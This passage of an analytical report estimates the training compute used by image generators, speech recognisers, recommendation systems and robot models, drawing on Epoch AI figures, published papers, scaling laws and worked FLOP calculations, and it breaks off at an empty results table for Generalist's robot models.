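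Their work also shows that such exponents are easy to get wrong. They found that video models are unusually sensitive to the learning rate and to the batch size, the number of examples per update. When they kept both fixed instead of tuning them for each run, their fitted law overestimated the best model size by about two-thirds at 10²² FLOP. Poorly matched learning rates had also led Kaplan and colleagues to recommend models that were too large.

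Image models need more data for their size than language models. Chickering and colleagues put the best ratio at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio for language models. At the same compute, using twice the optimal amount of data raised the loss by less than 0.5%, while using too little did much more harm. Movie Gen used about 300 tokens per parameter if all its clips were full length, which is near the best ratio, although that ratio comes from still images.

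How much further image models can improve is less certain. Chickering and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula:

L = A × C^−α + β

Here β is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Including the smallest model in the fit gave α = 0.037 and β = 0.39, while excluding it gave α = 0.014 and β almost zero. Both fits imply that using ten times more compute than the largest runs would lower the loss by about 3%, but they give very different limits to the improvement. Loss is also an imperfect measure of image quality, and the best ratio of data to parameters ranged from 121 to 294 across six common quality scores.

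These laws don't explain why still-image models stopped growing. Extrapolated to Parti's compute, the Luma AI formula gives a model with about 16 billion parameters, trained on 3.4 billion images of 512 × 512 pixels. Public datasets already contain over a billion images, and diffusion models can be trained on the same images several times with little harm.

A more likely reason is that good image models have not needed more compute. Epoch AI found in mid-2025 that Recraft V3, from a developer with modest resources, was near the top of the image leaderboards, and it identified no image model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Better designs have also reduced the compute required. Ge and colleagues trained their final model, which generates both images and video, in about 600 H100-days, or 1.7 × 10²² FLOP at 33% utilisation. It was competitive with Z-Image-Turbo on two tests of how well images match their descriptions,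 while using a twentieth as much chip time.

### Image generation inside language models

Some of the largest image generators may not appear in the record because they are part of general language models. A network trained to produce text and images together has no separate image training run to count. OpenAI gave GPT-4o built-in image generation in March 2025. Google sells its image model, Nano Banana, as part of the Gemini family, and Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page also lists Gemini Omni, with the slogan "Create anything from anything".

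Epoch AI's labels do not reliably identify the models that generate images. GPT-4 Turbo carries the image generation label, although in ChatGPT it passed image requests to DALL-E 3, a separate model. If it counted, its 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be the record, at 43 times Parti's compute. GPT-4o, which can generate images itself, is listed at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the label. Either total would greatly overstate the compute used to learn image generation. Estimating the true share would require the proportion of image tokens in training, which OpenAI has not published.

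## Speech models

Training compute for speech recognition models jumped around 2020 and has hardly grown since. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's DistBelief Speech took 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in December 2012, and by July 2018 the record, held by an IBM model, was still only 4.3 × 10¹⁷. Less than two years later, Google trained a recogniser with 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 19,000 times as much. The jump was probably less sudden than it looks, because Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for some large earlier recognisers, such as Baidu's Deep Speech 2 from 2015.

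The table gives Epoch AI's compute figures for the main recognisers since then. The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rates are for LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with an easier test set, "clean", and a harder one, "other".

| System | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Hours of audio | Word error rate, clean / other (%) |
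|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextNet + Noisy Student | Google | May 2020 | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 960 transcribed, 60,000 untranscribed | 1.7 / 3.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Facebook | June 2020 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 960 transcribed, 53,200 untranscribed | 1.8 / 3.3 |
| Conformer + wav2vec 2.0 + Noisy Student | Google | October 2020 | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 960 transcribed, 60,000 untranscribed | 1.4 / 2.6 |
| HuBERT | Facebook | June 2021 | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 960 transcribed, 60,000 untranscribed | 1.8 / 2.9 |
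| Whisper | OpenAI | September 2022 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 680,000 with web transcripts | 2.7 / 5.2 (later version) |

Epoch AI dates the first system to January 2020, but Google published it in May.

### From transcribed audio to web audio

The simplest method is to train a network on recordings paired with correct transcripts. *ContextNet* (2020) reports error rates of 1.9% and 4.1% for a Google network with 113 million parameters, trained only on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of transcribed speech.

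*Improved Noisy Student Training for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks to the training data, using the teacher-and-student method that Google had already applied to images. The teacher transcribed the audio with the help of a small language model, and the student trained on recordings with stretches of time and bands of frequency blanked out. Google trained five generations of networks this way, and the last had error rates of 1.7% and 3.4%.

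Facebook's *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) learns from untranscribed audio. The network converts each second of sound into 49 lists of numbers and hides about half of them. For each hidden moment, it has to pick the right sound unit from a set that includes 100 wrong ones, taken from other hidden moments in the same recording. To do this well, it has to learn which sounds tend to go together. Fine-tuning on transcribed speech then trains it to convert speech into letters. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, the error rates were 4.8% and 8.2%.

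In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict a label from a fixed set for each hidden slice of sound, instead of picking the right answer from several candidates. They created the labels by grouping short slices into 100 clusters by acoustic similarity. They then clustered the network's internal representations, which gave labels that matched real speech sounds much better, and trained again on those.

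Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) returned to training on transcripts, but took them from the web. For Whisper, the model introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, they collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts. They filtered out transcripts that other speech recognisers had probably written, which often lacked commas or were entirely in capitals, but did not check each remaining transcript by hand.

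Whisper was not trained on LibriSpeech and did worse on it than its predecessors, which were, but it did far better on other test sets. Radford and colleagues compared a later version of Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model that had the same 2.7% error rate on clean LibriSpeech. Across 13 other test sets, the average error rate was 12.8% for Whisper and 29.3% for the wav2vec model.

### Whether the record has moved since 2020

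Epoch AI's figures for the two Google systems seem to cover different things. Park and colleagues trained each of their five generations on 128 TPU chips for one to three days. Assuming third-generation chips, which Google later rated at 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 40% utilisation, five generations of three days each come to exactly Epoch AI's figure:

5 × 128 × 3 × 86,400 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

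The October system combined wav2vec 2.0's hidden stretches with the teacher-and-student method. In *Pushing the Limits of Semi-Supervised Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2020), the largest network took four days of pretraining and up to three of fine-tuning on 256 chips:

256 × 7 × 86,400 × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

This estimate again matches Epoch AI's, but it leaves out the earlier networks that served as teachers. Including them gives 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the October system probably used the most training compute of the five in the table. Counting operations supports the estimate from chip time. For pretraining the largest network, the 6ND rule gives 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and chip time gives 4.4 × 10²¹.

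Epoch AI's figures for the Facebook models look several times too high. By the 6ND rule, training took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for wav2vec 2.0 and about 7 × 10²⁰ for HuBERT. Facebook trained wav2vec 2.0 on 128 V100 chips for 5.2 days, which would have required 54% utilisation to reach Epoch AI's figure. Neither model held the compute record, so the correction doesn't change the overall trend.

The figure for Whisper excludes the second version of its largest model, which Radford and colleagues trained for 2.5 times as long. This implies about 1.05 × 10²² FLOP. The largest documented speech recognisers of 2020 and 2022 therefore both took roughly 10²² FLOP to train. Over the same two years, the record training compute for language models rose almost ninefold.

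### Three explanations for the plateau

One possible reason for the plateau is that recognisers had become about as good as people. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 reported a human error rate of 5.8% on clean LibriSpeech, against 5.3% for its system, and suggested that little room for improvement remained. Google disproved this by reaching 1.4% in 2020, but Radford and colleagues point out that a system trained on LibriSpeech learns the quirks of that dataset. In a fairer comparison, on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, the error rate of professional transcribers working without software was only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

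Whisper's gains from more data also shrank as it approached that level in English. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on different amounts of audio:

| Hours of audio | Word error rate, English (%) | Word error rate, many languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

The last 12.5-fold increase in training data lowered the English error rate by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether speech recognition had little room left to improve or their models had trained too little for that much data.

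Later results favour the second reading. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser from Tencent with English error rates of 5.5% on Common Voice, 2.5% on FLEURS and 2.4% on TED talks. The second version of Whisper had 9.0%, 4.4% and 4.0%. The two teams may have cleaned up the transcripts differently before scoring them, but a drop of about 40% on all three is hard to explain that way. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports a fall from 4.7% to 1.7% between two releases by one Chinese company.

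Some speech remains difficult to recognise. Tencent's recogniser had an error rate of 21.5% on Mandarin meetings recorded with distant microphones. An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter most to users. In *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026), a later Whisper model and Nvidia's much smaller Parakeet both had word error rates near 10% on workplace recordings. However, Whisper preserved 87% of key values such as phone numbers and file paths, while Parakeet preserved 79%. Human-level accuracy can therefore explain a loss of interest in English audiobooks, but not a general halt.

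A shortage of transcribed speech is a better explanation for the years before 2020. Zhang and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on LibriSpeech's 960 transcribed hours, with and without pretraining on untranscribed audio. The error rates are for the harder test set:

| Parameters | Without pretraining (%) | With pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 600 million | 4.9 | 3.5 |
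| 1 billion | 5.6 | 3.3 |

Speech models trained only on transcribed audio got worse as they got larger, so there was no reason to use more compute. Untranscribed audio removed this limit for English, but it still applies to less common languages. For those languages, Radford and colleagues found that halving the error rate took about 16 times as much transcribed audio.

Developers have since learned to generate transcripts automatically. Tencent collected tens of millions of hours of speech from the web, transcribed it with several speech recognisers and combined their outputs by vote. After balancing the subjects and removing redundant recordings, it trained a better model on half the data. A shortage of transcripts is therefore unlikely to explain the plateau after 2022, at least in Chinese and English.

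The remaining explanation is that recognisers have to be small and fast, because phones and call centres need transcripts immediately and at low cost. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) lists speed and a price of $0.10 per hour of audio among its selling points. The smaller recogniser in Alibaba's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) has 600 million parameters and can transcribe 2,000 seconds of speech per second when handling 128 recordings at once.

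*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) projected what several fields would need to reach ambitious accuracy targets, and for speech a small model was also enough. Doubling the data cut the error by about 18% in speech but by less than 5% in language modelling, so the projected model sizes were 727 million parameters for speech and 23.8 billion for language. One pass through the data would take about 10²⁰ FLOP for speech and over 300 times as much for language. The projection came before the plateau and got the size of speech models about right, since Whisper's largest version has 1.55 billion parameters.

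A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains for long enough, but this is difficult with speech. At 50 steps per second of sound, training a billion-parameter network takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per hour of audio, so reaching 10²³ FLOP would require over 90 million hours, more than 130 times Whisper's dataset. The limit on model size therefore matters mainly in combination with the amount of audio available, and together they probably best explain why separate recognisers stayed near 10²² FLOP.

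### Recognisers built on language models

Many of the newest speech systems attach an audio encoder to a language model, which writes the transcript. The language model can use what it learned from text to choose between words that sound alike. It has also trained on far more language than a recogniser could learn from recordings. At 150 words per minute, Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio contain about 6 billion words, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens.

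None of the recent developers discussed here has published a training compute figure, but *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) has enough detail for an estimate. The Chinese company iFlytek trained an encoder with 650 million parameters on 13 million hours of audio. Assuming 50 steps per second and a single pass:

13 million × 3,600 × 50 × 6 × 650 million ≈ 9 × 10²¹ FLOP

A second, frozen network supplied the labels for this training, and running it added about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. In total, the encoder took about as much compute as the largest recognisers of 2020 and 2022.

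The language model behind it probably took far more compute to train. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so each trillion tokens of training takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, and even Llama 2 was trained on two trillion in 2023. Most of the training compute for such a system therefore likely goes to learning text. The same applies to Tencent's and Alibaba's recognisers, since much of their training comes from larger general-purpose models.

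Compute for the audio part may have started growing again. iFlytek says it used about a tenth as much audio as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, which implies that Alibaba's model used roughly 130 million hours. Running that much audio once through an encoder like iFlytek's would take 9 × 10²² FLOP, though an encoder with fewer steps per second would need less.

More audio does not guarantee a better model. *ConvexLLM* (2026) reports that its model of the same name scored higher than Kimi-Audio on a test of voice assistants, although it used at most 271,000 hours of audio to adapt a language model to speech and Kimi-Audio used about 13 million. iFlytek likewise matched Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash on most tasks with much less audio.

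### Speech generation

In published figures, standalone speech generators have used much less training compute than speech recognisers. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's VALL-E (2023), which imitates a voice from a three-second sample, at 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Meta's MultiBand Diffusion (2023), which reconstructs sound from a compressed form, at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Meta's AudioGen, also from 2023, used 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it produces sound effects from written descriptions, and Epoch AI classes it as audio, not speech. The much larger totals under the speech label belong to general models such as GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation but also handles text and images.

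## Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems choose which posts, products or advertisements to show each user. Epoch AI's table of notable models with known compute contains only one recommendation system, DLRM, which Facebook (now Meta) published in May 2019. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-2, released three months earlier, took about 475 times as much. Yet *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (Naumov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that recommenders accounted for more than half of the demand for training compute in Facebook's data centres. DLRM's training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much compute companies use for recommendation.

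### Embedding tables

Most large recommenders work in two steps. Retrieval picks a manageable number of candidates from millions of items, and ranking estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy each one. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) introduced DLRM, which does the ranking.

Some of the model's inputs are ordinary numbers, and others are categories, such as which user is looking or which page an advertisement links to. Each kind of category has an embedding table with one row for every possible value. A row is a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. To process one example, such as one user seeing one advertisement, the model looks up the relevant rows, and a small neural network turns the ordinary numbers into a vector of the same length. For every pair of vectors, the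 model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products to get a score for each pair. A second small network converts these scores into the probability of a click.

A recommendation model's embedding tables contain most of its parameters, but each training example uses very few of them. Facebook's tables in 2020 had tens of millions of rows with hundreds of numbers each. A table with 50 million rows of 200 numbers has 10 billion parameters, and an example that needs one row reads and updates only 200 of them.

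This makes a recommender far cheaper to train than a dense text model of the same size, in which every token passes through every parameter. Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models*, trained recommenders with 12 trillion parameters on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, at up to 1.7 million examples per second. An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Even if every chip had run at its peak, the costs would compare as follows:

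recommender: 128 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.7 million ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per example

dense text model: 6 × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token

The text model needs at least 3,000 times as much compute per token as the recommender does per example. Training the text model on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while training the recommender on the same number of examples would take at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The main difficulty in training such a recommender is storing its embedding tables and moving their rows between chips.

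### Why public figures are so rare

Recommendation systems learn from records of user behavior, which companies keep private. Naumov and colleagues found few public datasets in 2019, and the larger of the two they used covers only 24 days of advertising clicks. Researchers outside the big platforms therefore can't train models comparable to the platforms' own.

Companies publish papers about their recommender designs, but they usually report improvements over an internal system they don't fully describe. An outsider can learn that a new model was 0.2% better without learning how good it was or how much compute it took. A recommender with more than a million monthly users would count as notable under Epoch AI's criteria, but this doesn't help measure compute growth if nobody outside the company knows its training compute.

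Recommenders often have no final version whose training compute can be measured. Mudigere and colleagues explain that developers first train a recommender offline on a large store of past data, then keep training it online after release on users' responses to its recommendations. New users and items appear constantly, so a model that stopped learning would soon be out of date.

### Recommenders trained like language models

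For years, extra compute did little to improve recommenders. Developers improved them mainly by designing better inputs by hand, such as a count of how often a user had clicked on a topic. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced these inputs with a chronological sequence of the items each user had seen and what the user did with each one. Their model, from Meta, is given an item and predicts the user's action, then is given the real action and the next item, much as a language model predicts the next token.

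This generative recommender learns from a prediction at every item in a single pass through a user's history. Traditional training processed the history again for each item, so the compute saved grows with the length of the history. Meta deployed versions with 1.5 trillion parameters, whereas the older design had stopped improving at about 200 billion. In an online test, the new ranking model raised the main measure of user engagement by 12.4%.

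Users' behaviour remained the essential input. In a retrieval test, the full model included the right item in its top 100 suggestions 36.9% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the older design and 11.6% for a version that used only the items' content.

Zhai and colleagues found that the new model kept improving over three orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted these formulas, among others:

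hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 × ln C

normalised entropy = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln C

C is training compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP per day. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the right item is in the top 100. Normalised entropy is the model's prediction error divided by the error of always guessing the average rate, so lower is better. Increasing compute tenfold raises the hit rate by 4.5 percentage points and lowers normalised entropy by 0.012. Zhai and colleagues regard a reduction of 0.001 as significant because it generally improves the main business measures by about 0.5%.

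The paper describes the results as a power law, like the scaling laws for text, but its plotted formulas are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the hit rate by the same absolute amount, which can't continue forever because a hit rate can't exceed 100%.

"Actions Speak Louder than Words" reports that its largest model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and Llama 2, but this is true only if a year of continual training counts as one run. GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, spread over 365 days, comes to 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day, which about 30 H100 chips could supply at 33% utilisation. The model was a large advance on earlier recommenders, but it needed a far smaller computing cluster than a language developer would use to train GPT-3 in a month or two.

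In 2025, the Chinese video platform Kuaishou developed OneRec, which combines retrieval and ranking in one generative model. Developers are also using later stages of language model training, such as reinforcement learning, in recommendation systems, as in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026).

### Scaling Meta's advertising models

Recommendation systems are limited more by response time than by data, which was the scarce resource for speech recognition. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the largest platforms produce far more tokens of user activity in a day than language models process in one or two months. But an advertising system has to rank hundreds of candidates within milliseconds.

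*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses a large model to improve ad ranking without slowing it. The large model reads a user's long history in the background, usually after the user buys something or takes another action an advertiser wants. It compresses the history into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which is stored. When the user next opens the app, a small model combines this vector with recent activity and the available advertisements. The large model uses more than 45 times as much compute on the user's history as the small one. About half of the large model's improvement in accuracy carries over to the final ranking.

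The team trained most test models on 30 billion examples each, using 128 H100 chips. Accuracy improved steadily with the logarithm of compute, but only if the model had a sensible shape:

| Layers | Width | Compute per example (million FLOP) | Change in normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 568 | −0.10% |
| 4 | 256 | 530 | −0.14% |
| 8 | 256 | 1,187 | −0.17% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,909 | −0.08% |

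The model that used the most compute improved the least, because it was very wide and had only two layers. The benefit of adding layers also depended on the inputs. Going from one layer to four lowered normalised entropy by 0.07% when items were identified only by ID number, and by 0.12% when the model also received descriptions of their content produced by other AI models. Content data was a poor substitute for behaviour data in the earlier retrieval test, but here it helped a larger model make better use of behaviour data.

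Two of the larger configurations used about 12 billion FLOP per example. Over 30 billion examples, this totals 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three times as much if the per-example figure covers only the forward pass. Either total is at least 90 times DLRM's but hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3's. The deployed system raised conversions (purchases and other actions advertisers want) by 4.3% on Facebook's Feed and Reels. Xiong and colleagues put its value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

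Meta's main advertising model, GEM, is much larger. Meta (2025) calls it the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation and credits it with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports cumulative gains of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook from its sequence models and other improvements, and no sign that the scaling law is levelling off. These figures combine the effects of several changes, so they don't show how much of the gain came from extra compute.

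GEM's training compute grew fourfold in 12 months, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). That is close to the long-run rate of 4.4 times per year for notable models, although the GEM figure covers only one model and one year.

Meta doesn't give a total in FLOP, but it does report using "several thousand" of the latest GPUs at 20 to 25% utilisation. One of its programs ran at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is above an H100's peak, so the chips are probably Nvidia Blackwells. Assuming 4,000 of them at 22% utilisation:

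4,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.22 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per day

At that speed, less than two days of training GEM would use as much compute as all of GPT-3's training. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, since "several thousand" is vague and Meta does part of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process faster.

### Counting a model that never stops training

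If a model's training never ends, its total compute depends on the period counted. The table shows this total over three periods for the two largest Meta models, assuming each trained at a constant speed.

| Model | One day (FLOP) | 30 days (FLOP) | One year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested by Zhai and colleagues | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GEM, rough estimate | 1.9 × 10²³ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |

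Over 30 days, GEM's estimated training compute is about a quarter of GPT-4's total. Over a year, it is more than three times GPT-4's total but only about a seventh of Grok 4's. Meta has not published how long GEM trains at full scale, so the yearly figure may be far too high.

Counting one year of training compute makes recommenders easy to compare, but it measures a rate, and the choice of a year is arbitrary. A lifetime total better fits the usual definition of training compute because it includes all the compute used to train the model. But that total keeps growing even if further training only keeps the model current with new products and changing tastes, so an old model could have a higher total than a better new one.

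The initial offline run is the closest equivalent to a language model's pretraining, but counting only that run would leave out later learning, which may matter a great deal after a few years. Another option is to measure the compute needed to train an equally good model from scratch, as OpenAI did when it retrained OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the original compute. For most purposes, it would be clearest to publish the offline total and the daily rate of online training separately.

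GEM also has to transfer what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. If each smaller model's training compute included GEM's, as a fine-tuned model's includes its base model's, adding up their totals would count GEM's training run hundreds of times.

### AI compute outside the frontier companies

Recommenders are one of several uses of AI compute that public training records largely omit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including compute for research, training and running models. With the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta included, the share was probably still below half. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, partly because the number of sold chips already in use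 is unknown.

Epoch AI doesn't give a full breakdown of the rest, but its likely candidates include recommenders, smaller language model developers, companies that run openly available models, and work on images, audio, biology and robotics.

Meta's recommenders may have had computing power equal to about 1.15 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. That is comparable to Epoch AI's estimate for all of Anthropic, but only about 6% of the AI computing power sold worldwide. The figure assumes that recommenders used half of the computing power Meta owned, which Epoch AI estimates was equal to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that recommenders and frontier AI each took roughly half in mid-2025. The true figure may be lower, because Meta moved resources towards frontier AI late that year.

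Training GEM on 4,000 Blackwell chips, which equal about 10,000 H100s by peak speed, would use less than 1% of the estimated capacity for Meta's recommenders. Most of that capacity would have to go to running recommenders for billions of users, training the many smaller models and testing new designs, none of which would appear in a table of the largest training runs.

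## Robotics and self-driving models

Because text and video rarely include the motor commands a robot would need to repeat what they show, robot developers have far less training data than developers of recommendation systems, who get more with every click. Robot developers have found several ways around this, and the training compute of their systems varies widely. OpenVLA, a model for robot arms from Stanford and other institutions, used about two million times as much compute as Swift, a controller for racing drones that came out ten months earlier. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for these and four other systems.

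| System | What it controls | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | Simulated robot moving around buildings | December 2019 | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | Simulation |
| Gato | Robot arm, also games and chat | May 2022 | 4.0 × 10²¹ | Imitation |
| Swift | Racing drone | August 2023 | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ | Simulation |
| Octo-Base | Various robot arms | May 2024 | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | Imitation |
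| OpenVLA | Various robot arms | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Further training of an image-and-text model |
| RDT-1B | Two-armed robots | October 2024 | 4.1 × 10²² | Imitation |

### Three ways to train a robot

DD-PPO and Swift were trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, where a robot can crash thousands of times without damage. Swift needed very little compute because it had one narrow task, and a small network was enough to turn the drone's estimated position and speed into flight commands. DD-PPO navigated using camera images, which takes a larger network and much more training.

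Epoch AI's robotics figures exclude the compute used to run simulations or generate training data, which can be a large omission. GR00T N1, Nvidia's 2025 model for humanoid robots, took 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Some of its training data came from Nvidia's Cosmos world models, the largest of which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21 times as much. Nvidia also built Cosmos for other purposes, so only part of that compute should be counted toward GR00T N1.

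Gato, Octo and RDT-1B learned mainly by imitation. Typically, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation), and the network learns to predict the person's commands from camera images and a written instruction. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes Octo as a purpose-built network with 93 million parameters. Its developers trained it on 800,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of data from many laboratories.

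*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) of the same name. A VLA starts as a model of images and text and then learns to output movements. Each command to OpenVLA's robot arm consists of seven numbers. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 steps and represented the steps with the 256 tokens the language model used least. The model could then learn to control the arm by predicting the next token, with the same software used to train language models.

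### How much compute OpenVLA inherited

Epoch AI counts inherited compute for robots too, from every existing network that affects the robot's movements. OpenVLA contains the language model Llama 2-7B and two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. Its developers trained the combined network on 970,000 robot recordings, using 64 Nvidia A100 chips for 14 days, or about 21,500 chip-hours. At the A100's 16-bit peak speed and 33% utilisation, the robot training took:

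21,500 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 8.0 × 10²¹ FLOP

Adding Epoch AI's figures for the three existing networks gives:

| Part of OpenVLA's training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² |
| DINOv2 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |
| SigLIP | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Robot training | 8.0 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 1.04 × 10²³ |

Robot training accounted for about 8% of the total compute, and Llama 2-7B for four-fifths. At 50% utilisation, robot training would be 11%, and the total would round to Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The table omits the step that joined the language model to the encoders. That step used about a million examples and would have taken well under 10²⁰ FLOP.

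The developers also made 27 passes through the robot recordings, whereas language model developers usually make one or two through their data. They found that the robot kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly. A single pass took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Robot training for some later VLAs took even less compute. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports two stages that together took 39 hours on 64 A100s, or about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the same utilisation. When its developers halved the number of passes through the data in the first stage, average success was 61.5%, compared with 56.2% for the main version, so there was no sign that the extra passes helped.

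### Growth without inherited compute

Separating out the robot training changes the trend considerably:

| System | Date | Total (FLOP) | Robot training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | up to 2 × 10²² |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | about 8 × 10²¹ |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | about 1 × 10²³ |

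OpenAI trained its robot hand in simulation without a base model. Google DeepMind built RT-2 on PaLI-X, which took 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Based on the rounded totals for the two models, robot training added at most 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Training compute for the leading models that handle objects grew about 4.5-fold per year between 2018 and August 2025, according to Epoch AI's trend line, almost the same rate as for notable models in general. Compute for robot training alone grew about 2.3-fold per year from OpenAI's robot hand to GR00T N1.5. This lower rate is based on only two systems, and Epoch AI estimated robot training compute for only 10 of the 26 models in its dataset, among which GR00T N1.5 had the most.

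By total compute, the largest systems in the dataset are still PaLM-SayCan and a related Google system from 2022, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Google used its language model PaLM, unchanged, to choose which skill a robot should use next, and PaLM accounts for the whole figure to two significant digits. The record for total compute has not risen since 2022, though the compute used for robot training kept growing.

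Epoch AI estimates that the largest robotic manipulation models use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models. GR00T N1.5's robot training used 0.02% of Grok 4's total training compute.

### Robot data and its scaling laws

The OpenVLA paper puts the largest datasets for robot manipulation at 100,000 to 1 million examples. The full Open X-Embodiment collection had more than 2 million, but OpenVLA was trained on fewer than half of them because it needed recordings with similar cameras and a single arm.

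Generalist AI, a robotics company, considers teleoperation expensive and hard to scale up, so it instead collects data from low-cost devices that people wear while doing ordinary tasks. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a total of 270,000 hours in November 2025, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. Recording 10,000 hours a week would take 250 people working 40-hour weeks. By April 2026, Generalist had half a million hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, recording that much would cost $10 million before equipment and supervision.

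Even this dataset supports only a modest training run by the standards of language models. Suppose a model the size of OpenVLA processed six images per second of recording, at 256 tokens per image. One pass through half a million hours would take:

500,000 × 3,600 × 6 × 256 × 6 × 7 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than half of GPT-3's training compute. Generalist hasn't published enough about its models to show how close they are to this example.

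For its GEN-0 models, Generalist found that the error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

L = (D₀ ÷ D)^α

L is the error on a task after fine-tuning, D is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and D₀ and α are constants fitted to each task. Generalist did not give the values of these constants, so outsiders can't use the law to make predictions. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data, while those with 7 billion continued to improve.

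Tests on real robots also favoured pretraining. Generalist compared the success rates of three systems, using about an hour of robot data per task to adapt GEN-1, its April 2026 model:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
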